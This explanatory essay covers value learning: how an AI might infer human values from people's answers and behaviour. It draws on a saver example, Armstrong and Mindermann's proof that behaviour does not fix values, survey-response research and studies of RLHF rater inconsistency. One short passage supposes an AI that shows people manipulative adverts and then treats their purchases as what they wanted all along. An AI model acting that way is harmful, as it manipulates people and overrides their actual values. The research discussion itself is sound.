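# Learning Human Values from People's Answers When Observation Cannot Settle What the Answers Mean

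## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so researchers hope that a machine can learn them from evidence about people. LessWrong, a discussion forum on AI and rationality, traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which proposed giving an artificial agent a pool of possible goals, each with a probability, instead of one fixed goal. What people say about their own values is an obvious source of evidence, but an answer only counts as evidence under some interpretation, and the same answers usually allow several.

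### The saver

A woman tells an interviewer that she wants to save for old age. She has a savings account, and she withdraws the money whenever she can. At least three readings fit:

- She values a secure old age and is weak-willed. Her answer is sincere and the withdrawals are mistakes.
- She values spending. The withdrawals are what she wants, and she gives the interviewer the answer that sounds respectable.
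- She wants both, at different times: saving when she sits down to talk about it, spending when the money is within reach.

The right way to help her depends on which reading is correct. If she is weak-willed, a helpful machine would put the money out of her reach. If she only gave the respectable answer, it would leave the account alone. If her wants change between the interview and the bank, it would have to decide which wants should count for more.

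Many people are somewhat like her. In *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) surveyed employees of a large American food company about their workplace retirement accounts, then checked the answers against the account records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 called their saving rate too low. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise it in the next few months, and 3 did so within four months. The sample was small (195 usable replies, so the 3 represent six or seven people), and failing to put more money in is milder than taking it out. Still, the records rule out the explanation that these people were wrong about their own finances. Those who called their rate too low did contribute less, on average 5.8 per cent of income against 9.0 per cent among those who thought their rate about right. Choi and colleagues wrote that it is "not clear what subjects mean when they say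 that they save too little".

### Predicting her and interpreting her

Suppose an AI has watched the saver for so long that it can predict everything she will do, including what she will tell the interviewer, what she would tell her mother, how much she would take out on a given day, and how she would reply if somebody asked whether she was weak-willed. Someone who holds any of the three readings can accept all of these predictions, so their coming true does not favour one reading over another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start from this situation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the observing agent has perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour and point out that it can then learn nothing more by watching. Predicting people is a different task from interpreting them, so a machine could predict someone perfectly without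 having begun to interpret her.

Offering the saver an account that she cannot touch until she is 65 would not settle whether she wants to save and knows her own weakness. Her choice would also need interpreting, since signing up for a locked account looks respectable too. Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied a comparable offer in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, using contracts by which people commit themselves to a level of gym attendance. About half of those who took up a contract to go more often also took up a contract to go less often, and take-up had little to do with estimates of how far people's choices drift from their earlier plans. These results may not carry over to pensions, so the saver's response would still be worth having.

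### Policy, reward function, planner, bias

Armstrong and Mindermann provide terms for stating the problem exactly. The saver's *policy* is the complete rule for what she would do or say in every situation, so it covers her talk as well as her withdrawals. Her *values* are what she wants or holds good, as distinct from what she says or does. A *reward function* represents values numerically by giving each action in each situation a score. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's good sense, haste, forgetfulness and error. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

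Each reading of the saver pairs a planner with a reward function, R. In the weak-will reading, R scores leaving the money at 1 and withdrawing it at 0, and scores an honest answer at 1 and a dishonest one at 0. The planner picks the higher-scoring action in conversation and the lower-scoring one when cash is within reach. In the respectability reading, R scores withdrawing the money at 1 and leaving it at 0, and scores the respectable answer at 1 and a frank one at 0. This planner always picks the higher-scoring action. With either pair, she says that she wants to save but withdraws the money. Both pairs are *compatible* with her policy, which means only that each reproduces it.

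A *bias* is a systematic gap between what a person does and what would best serve their values. The saver loses a point at every withdrawal if she is weak-willed, but nothing if she is merely respectable. So to identify a bias from her conduct, we must already have decided what her values are or how well she pursues them.

The reading on which her wants change fits the scheme less well. If the scores depend on the situation, talk of saving can score high in the interview and withdrawing can score high at the bank, but the respectable reading uses these same scores. The two readings differ over whether she means what she says in the interview, and a score for saying it leaves that out. In his *Reward learning summary* (2017), Armstrong concedes that important parts of human values do not fit easily into planners and reward functions.

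### From watching to asking

The standard technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, assumes a planner, and searches for a reward function that would have led that planner to behave that way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and still found a large set of reward functions that fit it. Many later researchers assume a noisier planner, who picks better actions more often than worse ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a very successful application, in which a model learned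 travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

A model can also fit behaviour perfectly and get the reward wrong. Rawat and Rust show this with a trivial estimate that is always available, which sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose the saver withdraws nine times in ten. Withdrawing then scores log 0.9, or about −0.11, and leaving the money scores log 0.1, or about −2.30. A noisy planner with these scores also withdraws nine times in ten. But the scores only restate her habits, with her hopes and fears about the future absorbed into them, so the model would still forecast nine withdrawals in ten if the bank trebled its interest rate.

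Observing her under different bank rules can correct that fault if the AI assumes the right planner, but if it assumes the wrong one, more observation may make matters worse. If she is weak-willed and the AI takes her to be nearly rational, it will treat every withdrawal as further evidence that she loves to spend. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot show which planner to assume, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still starts from that result.

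In economics, *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists passive choices and choices between now and later among the cases where the two are likely to differ. At three companies that Choi and colleagues examined, between 26 and 43 per cent of employees had joined the retirement plan after six months in the job. When the companies began to enrol new employees automatically unless they opted out, the share rose to between 86 and 96 per cent. The new default is unlikely to have made that many more employees want a pension, so enrolment is not a direct guide to what they value.

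Copying people also limits how much a machine can help them. A machine that imitated the saver would speak warmly of saving and then empty the account. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an introductory essay, argues that imitation can at best match what people do, whereas a machine that had learned what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves.

Asking people what they want seems to avoid these difficulties, because people can describe wants they fail to act on. People often cannot state the rules behind their values, but they can judge cases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by researchers at OpenAI, therefore proposes asking people many questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, training a model of their values on the answers, and having the AI act on the model. The researchers did not expect the answers to be reliable, because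 people are biased, lack knowledge and have limited time to think, and the wording of a question may change the quality of the reply.

### "Why not ask… humans?"

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had already raised the question in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017). If we want to know about human values and human rationality, he wrote, "why not ask… humans?" He replied that people lie, mislead and hold inconsistent opinions. One could train the machine on a database in which people had labelled the lies, but the labels would be human answers too. If the saver's sister labels the interview answer insincere, the machine has her opinion and must interpret that as well.

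Armstrong argued that everything that goes into training an AI is a human answer of some sort, so the practical question is which answers to use and in what order. He suggested that people should first pick out the emotions and the stories about themselves that matter to them, and train the AI to recognise these. The AI should turn to what people say about their values only after that. An AI that could recognise shame might look for it in the saver at the bank counter or in the interview. Armstrong admitted that the proposal was vague and that different people and cultures would fill it in differently.

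It also depends on what Armstrong calls a *normative assumption*, an assumption about values or rationality that selects among compatible pairs and that nobody can deduce from observation. One example is "What she says calmly about her old age is true of her values", which favours the interpretation that she is weak-willed. Another is "People want what they repeatedly choose", which favours the interpretation that she values spending. Her behaviour is the same under both. In an earlier post, *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong concluded that such an assumption is part of the definition of her values, rather than a tool for finding values that are already fixed.

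People rely on these assumptions constantly, often without noticing. Armstrong's example is anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Almost everyone calls this a bias. But if a buyer offers more because the seller was flattering, and the whole exchange is public, Armstrong would call paying more perfectly rational. The buyer's behaviour has the same form in each case, but the verdict changes because most people think that reputation matters and that a random number does not. One reader of the post added that a person could in principle enjoy being swayed by random numbers and pay for the pleasure, but we call anchoring a bias because we do not believe that people care about such things.

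These judgements use *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to others and to explain their behaviour by them. The saver's sister uses it when she says that the saver is sincere but can't be trusted not to withdraw money.

### What would make an interpretation correct

If an AI settles on the sister's view, that view might count as correct because the saver herself agrees with it. Her offhand opinion may be a poor guide, so the OpenAI researchers look to what a person would say after learning of their own biases, with all the relevant knowledge and as much time to think as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. This standard respects the fact that the life in question is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on a person's own verdict. They point out that people's assessments of their own values shift with things as slight as the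 order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In the saver's case there is also the difficulty that, if she says whatever sounds respectable, she may well admit to weak will, since that is a respectable failing.

Another possibility is that an interpretation is correct if other people would accept it. Armstrong and Mindermann call an interpretation "reasonable" in this sense when it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. People agree on many of these judgements, as with anchoring, but not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the saver's neighbours expect money to go to relatives in need, they might see her withdrawals as good sense and her talk of a pension as politeness.

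Alternatively, some state of her brain may amount to wanting to save, whether or not she or anyone else recognises it. An interpreter could then be wrong even if the saver and all her neighbours agreed with the interpretation. Armstrong's post on regret mentions the brain and body correlates of genuine regret as something to examine besides what people say. But a reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* objected that brain data need interpreting too. A burst of activity as she reaches the counter could be desire, or a temptation she would rather not have.

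In the 2017 summary, Armstrong thinks that settling a person's values is closer to defining them than to discovering them. A reader of the post on regret replied that this assumes moral anti-realism, the position that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. The dispute remains open, and it matters in practice for the saver. If she denies that she is weak-willed and her sister insists that she is, whether a helpful machine should lock the account depends on whose judgement counts, or on whether a fact could overrule them both.

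## How people arrive at answers about what they want

*The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides answering a question into four stages. Before the saver can tell the interviewer that she wants to save for old age, she has to understand the question, deciding, for example, whether "saving" covers only a pension or any money left at the end of the month. She then brings relevant beliefs and feelings to mind, perhaps about an aunt who grew old in poverty or a holiday she would like to take. She weighs these and forms a judgement. Finally, she chooses what to report, fitting her judgement to the answers on offer and to the person listening. Researchers have little direct evidence that people go through the stages one at a time, but the division helps locate where an answer can go wrong.

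### Understanding the question

In 1979 an American survey asked whether a married woman who did not want any more children should be able to have a legal abortion. 60.7 per cent of people said yes when this question came first, compared with 48.1 per cent when it followed a question about abortion when the baby was likely to have a serious defect.

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) discusses two explanations for the effect. People may assume that nobody asks the same thing twice, so after a question about birth defects they take the next one to be about women with other reasons. Their opinion would then be unchanged, but they would be answering a narrower question. Alternatively, not wanting more children may seem like a weak reason compared with a serious defect. An earlier study cast doubt on the first explanation, because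 when researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Stark and colleagues also found the effect in countries where neither explanation predicts it. After more than three decades, it is still unclear whether the two groups disagreed about abortion or answered different questions.

### Bringing considerations to mind

In 1947 the pollster Gallup asked Americans whether labour unions should be free to give money to political campaigns, and whether businesses should. The order of the two questions varied. As Stark and colleagues report, Schuman and Ludwig (1983) compared the answers:

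| | Yes, when asked first | Yes, when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Unions may contribute | 23% | 16% |
| Businesses may contribute | 14% | 24% |

Schuman and Ludwig suggested that people asked about one group think only about that group. The second question reminds them that the two groups are rivals and that fairness means treating them alike, so their second answer moves towards their first. The figures fit this explanation well. People asked about unions first ended up at 23 and 24 per cent, and people asked about businesses first at 14 and 16. Both sets of people treated unions and businesses about equally, but how much they would allow depended on which they were asked about first.

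Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people favour one group over the other, the order of the questions changed support for business contributions by four to six percentage points. It made no reliable difference in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where views of the two groups are similar. More educated people were no less affected. The effect can be much larger. In 1948, 37 per cent of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters, but 73 per cent said so when they were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

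The question about American reporters reminded people of fairness, which they value. One could argue that this reminder contaminated the second answer, but one could equally argue that the 37 per cent figure is the faulty one, because it came from people who had overlooked something they cared about.

### Forming a judgement

It is harder to argue that irrelevant numbers affect people's answers by reminding them of something relevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase, so careless answers might cost money.

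Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the rest. Yet students knew which of two related products they preferred, even though they didn't know how much either was worth to them. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

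Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine, and her number ends in 25. She might say yes or no to $25, for no particular reason. If she says yes, she treats that answer as a precedent and values the better wine at more than $25, so her prices are consistent with each other even though her first answer was arbitrary.

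The researchers ran another experiment to rule out that the students had lacked information about the products. They played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students, and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Before answering, some considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, although everyone had just heard the noise. Hearing it repeatedly did not remove the difference.

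### Choosing what to report

The saver may also reach a judgement but keep it to herself and give the respectable answer instead. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, examined how the method of asking and the wish to make a good impression affect replies. To test for this, researchers can randomly assign people to answer either an interviewer or a private form. If people like the saver described pensions less favourably on the form, that would suggest that some of their enthusiasm was meant to impress the interviewer. It would not show that the private answers were true, since people may also answer less carefully in private.

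An audience can also lead people to give an opinion when they have none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, reviews the survey literature and notes that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding "I don't know" to a survey's options dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

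### Failing to recognise one's own answer

If people's answers come from settled opinions, they should notice when somebody changes one of those answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) on 160 people they stopped in a park. Each participant rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

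The questionnaire was designed to secretly reverse some of its statements after participants had rated them. The original statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the reversed statements underneath. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for example, but the participant's rating was the same. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had meant a few minutes earlier.

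Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged how people defended the reversed ones. By their ratings, 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

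The undetected reversals shifted people's ratings by 4.4 points on average, and people missed nearly a third of reversals even when their original ratings were the most extreme. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better than others at noticing reversals, but those who felt strongly about the particular statement were. Politically active people caught more reversals on topical issues than on abstract principles.

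Hall and colleagues interpret their results charitably, as a sign that people are more open to both sides of a hard question than a number on a scale suggests. They considered two other explanations. One is that attitudes people fail to recognise are not real attitudes, but this would imply that about half of Swedes have no articulate view on the most prominent moral questions in their news. The other is that the rating scale missed people's true attitudes, but then it is odd that participants argued so convincingly for the reverse of their original answers.

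### Distorted values or constructed preferences

There are two general accounts of these effects. The first is that people have stable values, and answering distorts them. Tourangeau and Rasinski start from this kind of view in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*, where they treat attitudes as structures in long-term memory and ask how earlier questions interfere with each of the four stages. The second, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed, is that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. If so, there may be no earlier preference to recover. Survey researchers can work without choosing between these accounts. For example, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, Schaeffer and Presser describe the middle of the process as "retrieving or constructing an answer", which allows for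 both.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people choose one option over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. If people had a ranking in mind beforehand, choosing and pricing should both have revealed it. A defender of stable values can reply that one of the two methods distorts the ranking, but would then have to say which.

Experiments on what happens after a reversal give more support to construction. If the reversed answer had only misrepresented a stable value, people's later choices should still reflect that value. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites studies in which people who had accepted a switched photograph carried the false preference into later choices, and others in which undetected reversals of political answers changed people's voting intentions. Studies summarised in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness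 Paradigm* found that people tend to like an option more after choosing it, even without deception.

Other answers hardly change. In the 14 samples that Stark and colleagues collected, the same people answered two questions about abortion. The order of the questions changed support by up to 20.8 percentage points when the woman wanted no more children, but by no more than 3.5 points when a birth defect was likely. In some countries nearly everyone approved in the case of a defect, which left little room for change. But in the American Gallup sample about 73 per cent approved, and the order still made almost no difference. The business students' agreement that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball also suggests that they had some preference before they were asked.

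In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a response as more likely to be a genuine preference if it stays the same over time and under different wordings, predicts what the person chooses, and fits their related attitudes. But a person who remembers an arbitrary first choice and stays consistent with it, as Ariely and colleagues describe, will pass some of these tests, so consistent answers alone do not show that the preference existed before the first choice.

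The political scientist John Zaller proposed a view between these two accounts, in which people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, the saver's worry about ending up like her aunt and her wish for a holiday may both be lasting, but she has no lasting overall preference between them. This seems to fit most of the evidence, including the even-handed voters of 1947, who had a norm of fairness all along but did not always think of it.

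If people's answers are distorted reports of values they already hold, asking more and better questions should bring the interpreter closer to those values. If people construct their preferences when asked, even a careful question helps create the preference it measures, and averaging over many wordings gives an average of these constructed preferences. That average may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that it can be reasonable to train an AI on that preference.

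### The ratings that train language models

Developers already learn from human answers on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or score a chatbot's responses. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined how steady such ratings are.

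In PRISM, a public collection of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. One of the constructed preferences concerned a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored it at both 87 and 54.

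To measure how common such inconsistency is, the researchers compared pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of pairs, and in PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are, in 36 per cent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. PRISM's overall figure is presumably so much lower than its median rater's because the people who rated many similar pairs were more consistent. Some similar items may also deserve different scores. A stricter test used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that differed only in wording. In this test, 71 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a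 nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The remaining raters saw more harm, but they weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores everything near 100 will be very consistent, so filtering for consistency may select for severe raters.

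Repeating the same comparison after a delay is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare 75 pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries again. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent when they had originally called one response "much better" and fell to 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the pattern is consistent with strong preferences being real more often. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

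The wording of the instructions also affects how people answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among raters from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters had confirmed that the two versions described the same task. A new study with ten professional raters found a similar drop.

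Other results are more reassuring. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, so position did not sway them on average. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who saw a pair again in the opposite order never changed their ratings by more than one point on a five-point scale, though they were rating how similar the texts were, not which they preferred.

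Replacing people with AI judges would not remove the problem, because the order of the responses affects AI judges too. The three AI models in the concept-discovery study all favoured the second response, one of them more than 60 per cent of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, more often favoured the first. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2 per cent.

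Wu used the conjuring trick on RLHF raters. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of responses, and four times the next page showed the response they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They did not object in 91 per cent of cases. Because the switch came after the choice, this does not show that the original ratings were wrong. The responses were also unfamiliar and often close in quality; the raters agreed with the ratings already in the dataset only 56 per cent of the time. Nine raters never objected to a switch but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, so some knew more than they had said. Others gave reasons that matched the response they had actually chosen, as though they partly remembered it.

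Developers might not notice if many ratings were unreliable. When Wu reversed a random tenth of the ratings in a large training set, the resulting reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Consistency checks also miss cases where raters interpret the question differently but each sticks to one interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A developer who takes their disagreement for a difference in values will have misread both. People's views of AI can also affect their answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables that an AI had filled in, a task with right answers. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected.

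### What an interpreter has to separate

Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist who studies self-reports, observes in *Measurement* that when old and young people answer differently, the cause may be a true difference, a difference in how they produce their answers, or an unknown mixture. The same is true of two answers from one person. Experimenters get round this by changing one influence at random and comparing large groups. An interpreter with only the saver to talk to cannot do the same, since she can hear a question for the first time only once. Her statement that she wants to save for old age depends on at least these things:

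- Her values, including how much she cares about security later and about what she could buy now.
- Her beliefs, for instance about how long she will live and whether the bank is safe.
- The question as she understood it, which may have been about pensions, about thrift in general, or about whether she is a responsible person.
- The context, meaning the earlier questions, any figures the interviewer mentioned, and whatever was on her mind that day.
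- The audience: who was listening, what she thought they hoped to hear, and whether she minded disappointing them.

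## The proof that behaviour does not determine values

In a December 2018 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone cannot separate the saver's values from everything else that shapes her answers, even if the observer could see everything she will ever do. They show that any values are consistent with a person's behaviour. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour would not lead to the right values, though part of that argument is a conjecture.

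### What the observer knows

Armstrong and Mindermann assume a well-informed observer. The person acts in a world with a finite number of situations and actions, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The observer also knows the person's whole policy, π. The only unknowns are the planner p and the reward function R, whose scores lie between −1 and 1. A proposed pair must meet only one condition, compatibility, which means that p(R) = π.

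The proof also assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) acknowledge that this is a severe restriction, since it seems to exclude anyone who learns. But the results don't depend on it, because the description of the situation can include the person's history. The saver at the bank is then in a different situation if she has just talked with her mother, and she may act differently.

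Talking is an action, so a person's policy includes every answer she would give to any question, in any wording and in front of any audience. The draft gives the example of a contestant in a spelling contest who gets a word wrong, swears, says "I'm such an idiot", blushes and looks at the floor. Anyone in the room would conclude that the contestant had wanted to spell the word correctly. The observer in the proof learns nothing new from these reactions, because the policy already included them. Asking "Did you want to get it right?" afterwards would not help either, because the policy also included the reply.

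The policy doesn't describe how the contestant's brain produces all this behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to ask whether looking inside the brain would help determine a person's values.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

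Suppose someone claims that the saver cares only about how many pigeons are outside the bank. Under the matching planner, she praises saving and withdraws her money no matter what she values, so nothing she does contradicts the claim. If she says she has no interest in pigeons, the planner produces that statement too. We know the claim is absurd from our assumptions about what people care about and how they pursue it, but the observer in the proof has no such assumptions.

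Armstrong had published an informal version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017). One reader suggested that if only a finite number of pairs fit a person's behaviour, the observer would still have learned something about their values. Armstrong replied that the planner in the proof works with any reward function, so observing the behaviour rules none out.

Observation rules out a planner if no reward function would make it produce the person's policy. It also rules out particular combinations of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a study in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred both the tastes and the biases of simulated people walking past cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. The method worked fairly well, but the study considered only six planners, none of which systematically worked against its own reward function.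 Even then, some of the study's conclusions had the form "either this person's choices are very noisy or they fail to foresee their own temptations". Armstrong and Mindermann expect behaviour to support either-or conclusions like this, and only an assumption about the planner can turn them into a conclusion about values.

The same point holds for an observer who uses probabilities. Suppose that before watching the saver, the observer thinks the weak-will pair is three times as likely as the respectability pair. Both pairs predict everything she does, so each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the odds stay at three to one however long the observer watches. In symbols, P(p, R | π) is proportional to P(p, R) if p(R) = π, and is zero otherwise.

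Scientists face a similar problem but hardly notice it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour relativity over the angels, but an engineer would get the same results using either theory. Two accounts of a person's values can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acted on them would do very different things depending on which it used. One reader of the essay gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never taken heroin. An AI could conclude that the coffee is a mistake, forced on the person by tiredness. It could also conclude that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since after trying heroin the person would behave like someone who wants it.

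Even a complete description of a very simple agent does not settle what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then presses a second button until somebody presses the switch again. Armstrong offers three interpretations:

- The agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides it, like coercive brain surgery.
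- The agent wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it to do so, like a release from annoying social obligations.
- The agent always wants what it is doing, and the switch changes which button it enjoys.

A reader of the version Armstrong later reposted replied that if the switch lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, then it had damaged the agent, and the first interpretation would be correct. This may be a sensible rule, but it assumes that a change that lowers fitness cannot be a change in what the agent wants, and nothing about the buttons shows that.

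Advertising can work like the switch. If an AI shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the product, the AI might conclude that they wanted it all along. Their policy includes what they do when manipulated, so it is equally compatible with this conclusion and with the view that their values never changed and the AI overrode those values.

### Four more pairs for the saver

The planner in the proof is one of several that anyone can build mechanically from a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate pairs*, which are compatible with a policy but say nothing useful about values:

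- The *indifferent pair* puts everything into the planner. The planner returns π regardless, and the reward function scores every action 0.
- The *greedy pair* puts everything into the reward function, which scores an action 1 if the person takes it and 0 otherwise. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate score.
- The *anti-greedy pair* reverses both halves of the greedy pair. The reward function scores an action −1 if the person takes it and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the lowest score.

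The same reversal works on any compatible pair (p, R). Multiplying every score by −1 gives −R, and −p is the planner that reverses the sign of the scores it receives and then does what p would do with the result. The two minus signs cancel, so the *negated pair* (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R).

The table below gives the scores for the saver in two situations, starting with the weak-will interpretation.

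| | Weak will | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy | Negated weak will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: says she wants to save (what she does) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interview: says she would rather spend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank: withdraws the money (what she does) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bank: leaves the money | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The weak-will planner picks the higher score in the interview and the lower score at the bank, and its negation does the reverse. In the last column, the negated planner picks −1 in the interview, so she says she wants to save, and 0 at the bank, so she withdraws. All five columns, each with its own planner, therefore produce the same behaviour.

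A machine that tried to get her the highest scores would treat her very differently depending on the column. Under weak will, it would have her leave the money alone and say she wants to save. Under the greedy pair, it would have her withdraw the money and say she wants to save. Under the anti-greedy pair, it would have her leave the money alone and say she would rather spend. Under negated weak will, it would have her withdraw the money and say she would rather spend. These four pairs cover every combination of what she can say and do. Under the indifferent pair, the machine would have no reason to do anything.

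Asking her which column is correct only adds rows to the table, because her answer is more behaviour. If she replies "I'm weak-willed", that reply has a reward of 1 under the greedy pair and −1 under the anti-greedy pair, and the indifferent planner produces it regardless of reward.

In such a small table, the greedy pair has the same scores as the respectability interpretation, which is plausible. The two differ once there are more situations. Someone who thinks the saver wants to look respectable can still call it a mistake when she dials a wrong number. The greedy pair gives dialling the wrong number a score of 1 because she did it, so under that pair nothing she does can be a mistake.

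We could easily exclude these particular pairs by telling the machine that people are neither always rational nor always the reverse, and that they care about something. In a discussion under the repost, one reader proposed testing reward functions on simple cases, such as whether a person who picks up a knife in the kitchen would rather make a sandwich or stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any one reward function is easy, but thought a great many bad ones would survive, and that anyone who kept adding cases until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand. The reader thought a reasonable number of cases would generalise. Theorem 1 does not settle this disagreement, because it was about how much to assume.

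### Ambiguities that more observation removes

Researchers had known since 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning rarely yields a unique answer. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divided the causes into two groups. One kind of ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call representational and recommend ignoring, is only a matter of units. If four outcomes score 1, 2, 3 and 4, then subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and an agent behaves identically with either set of scores.

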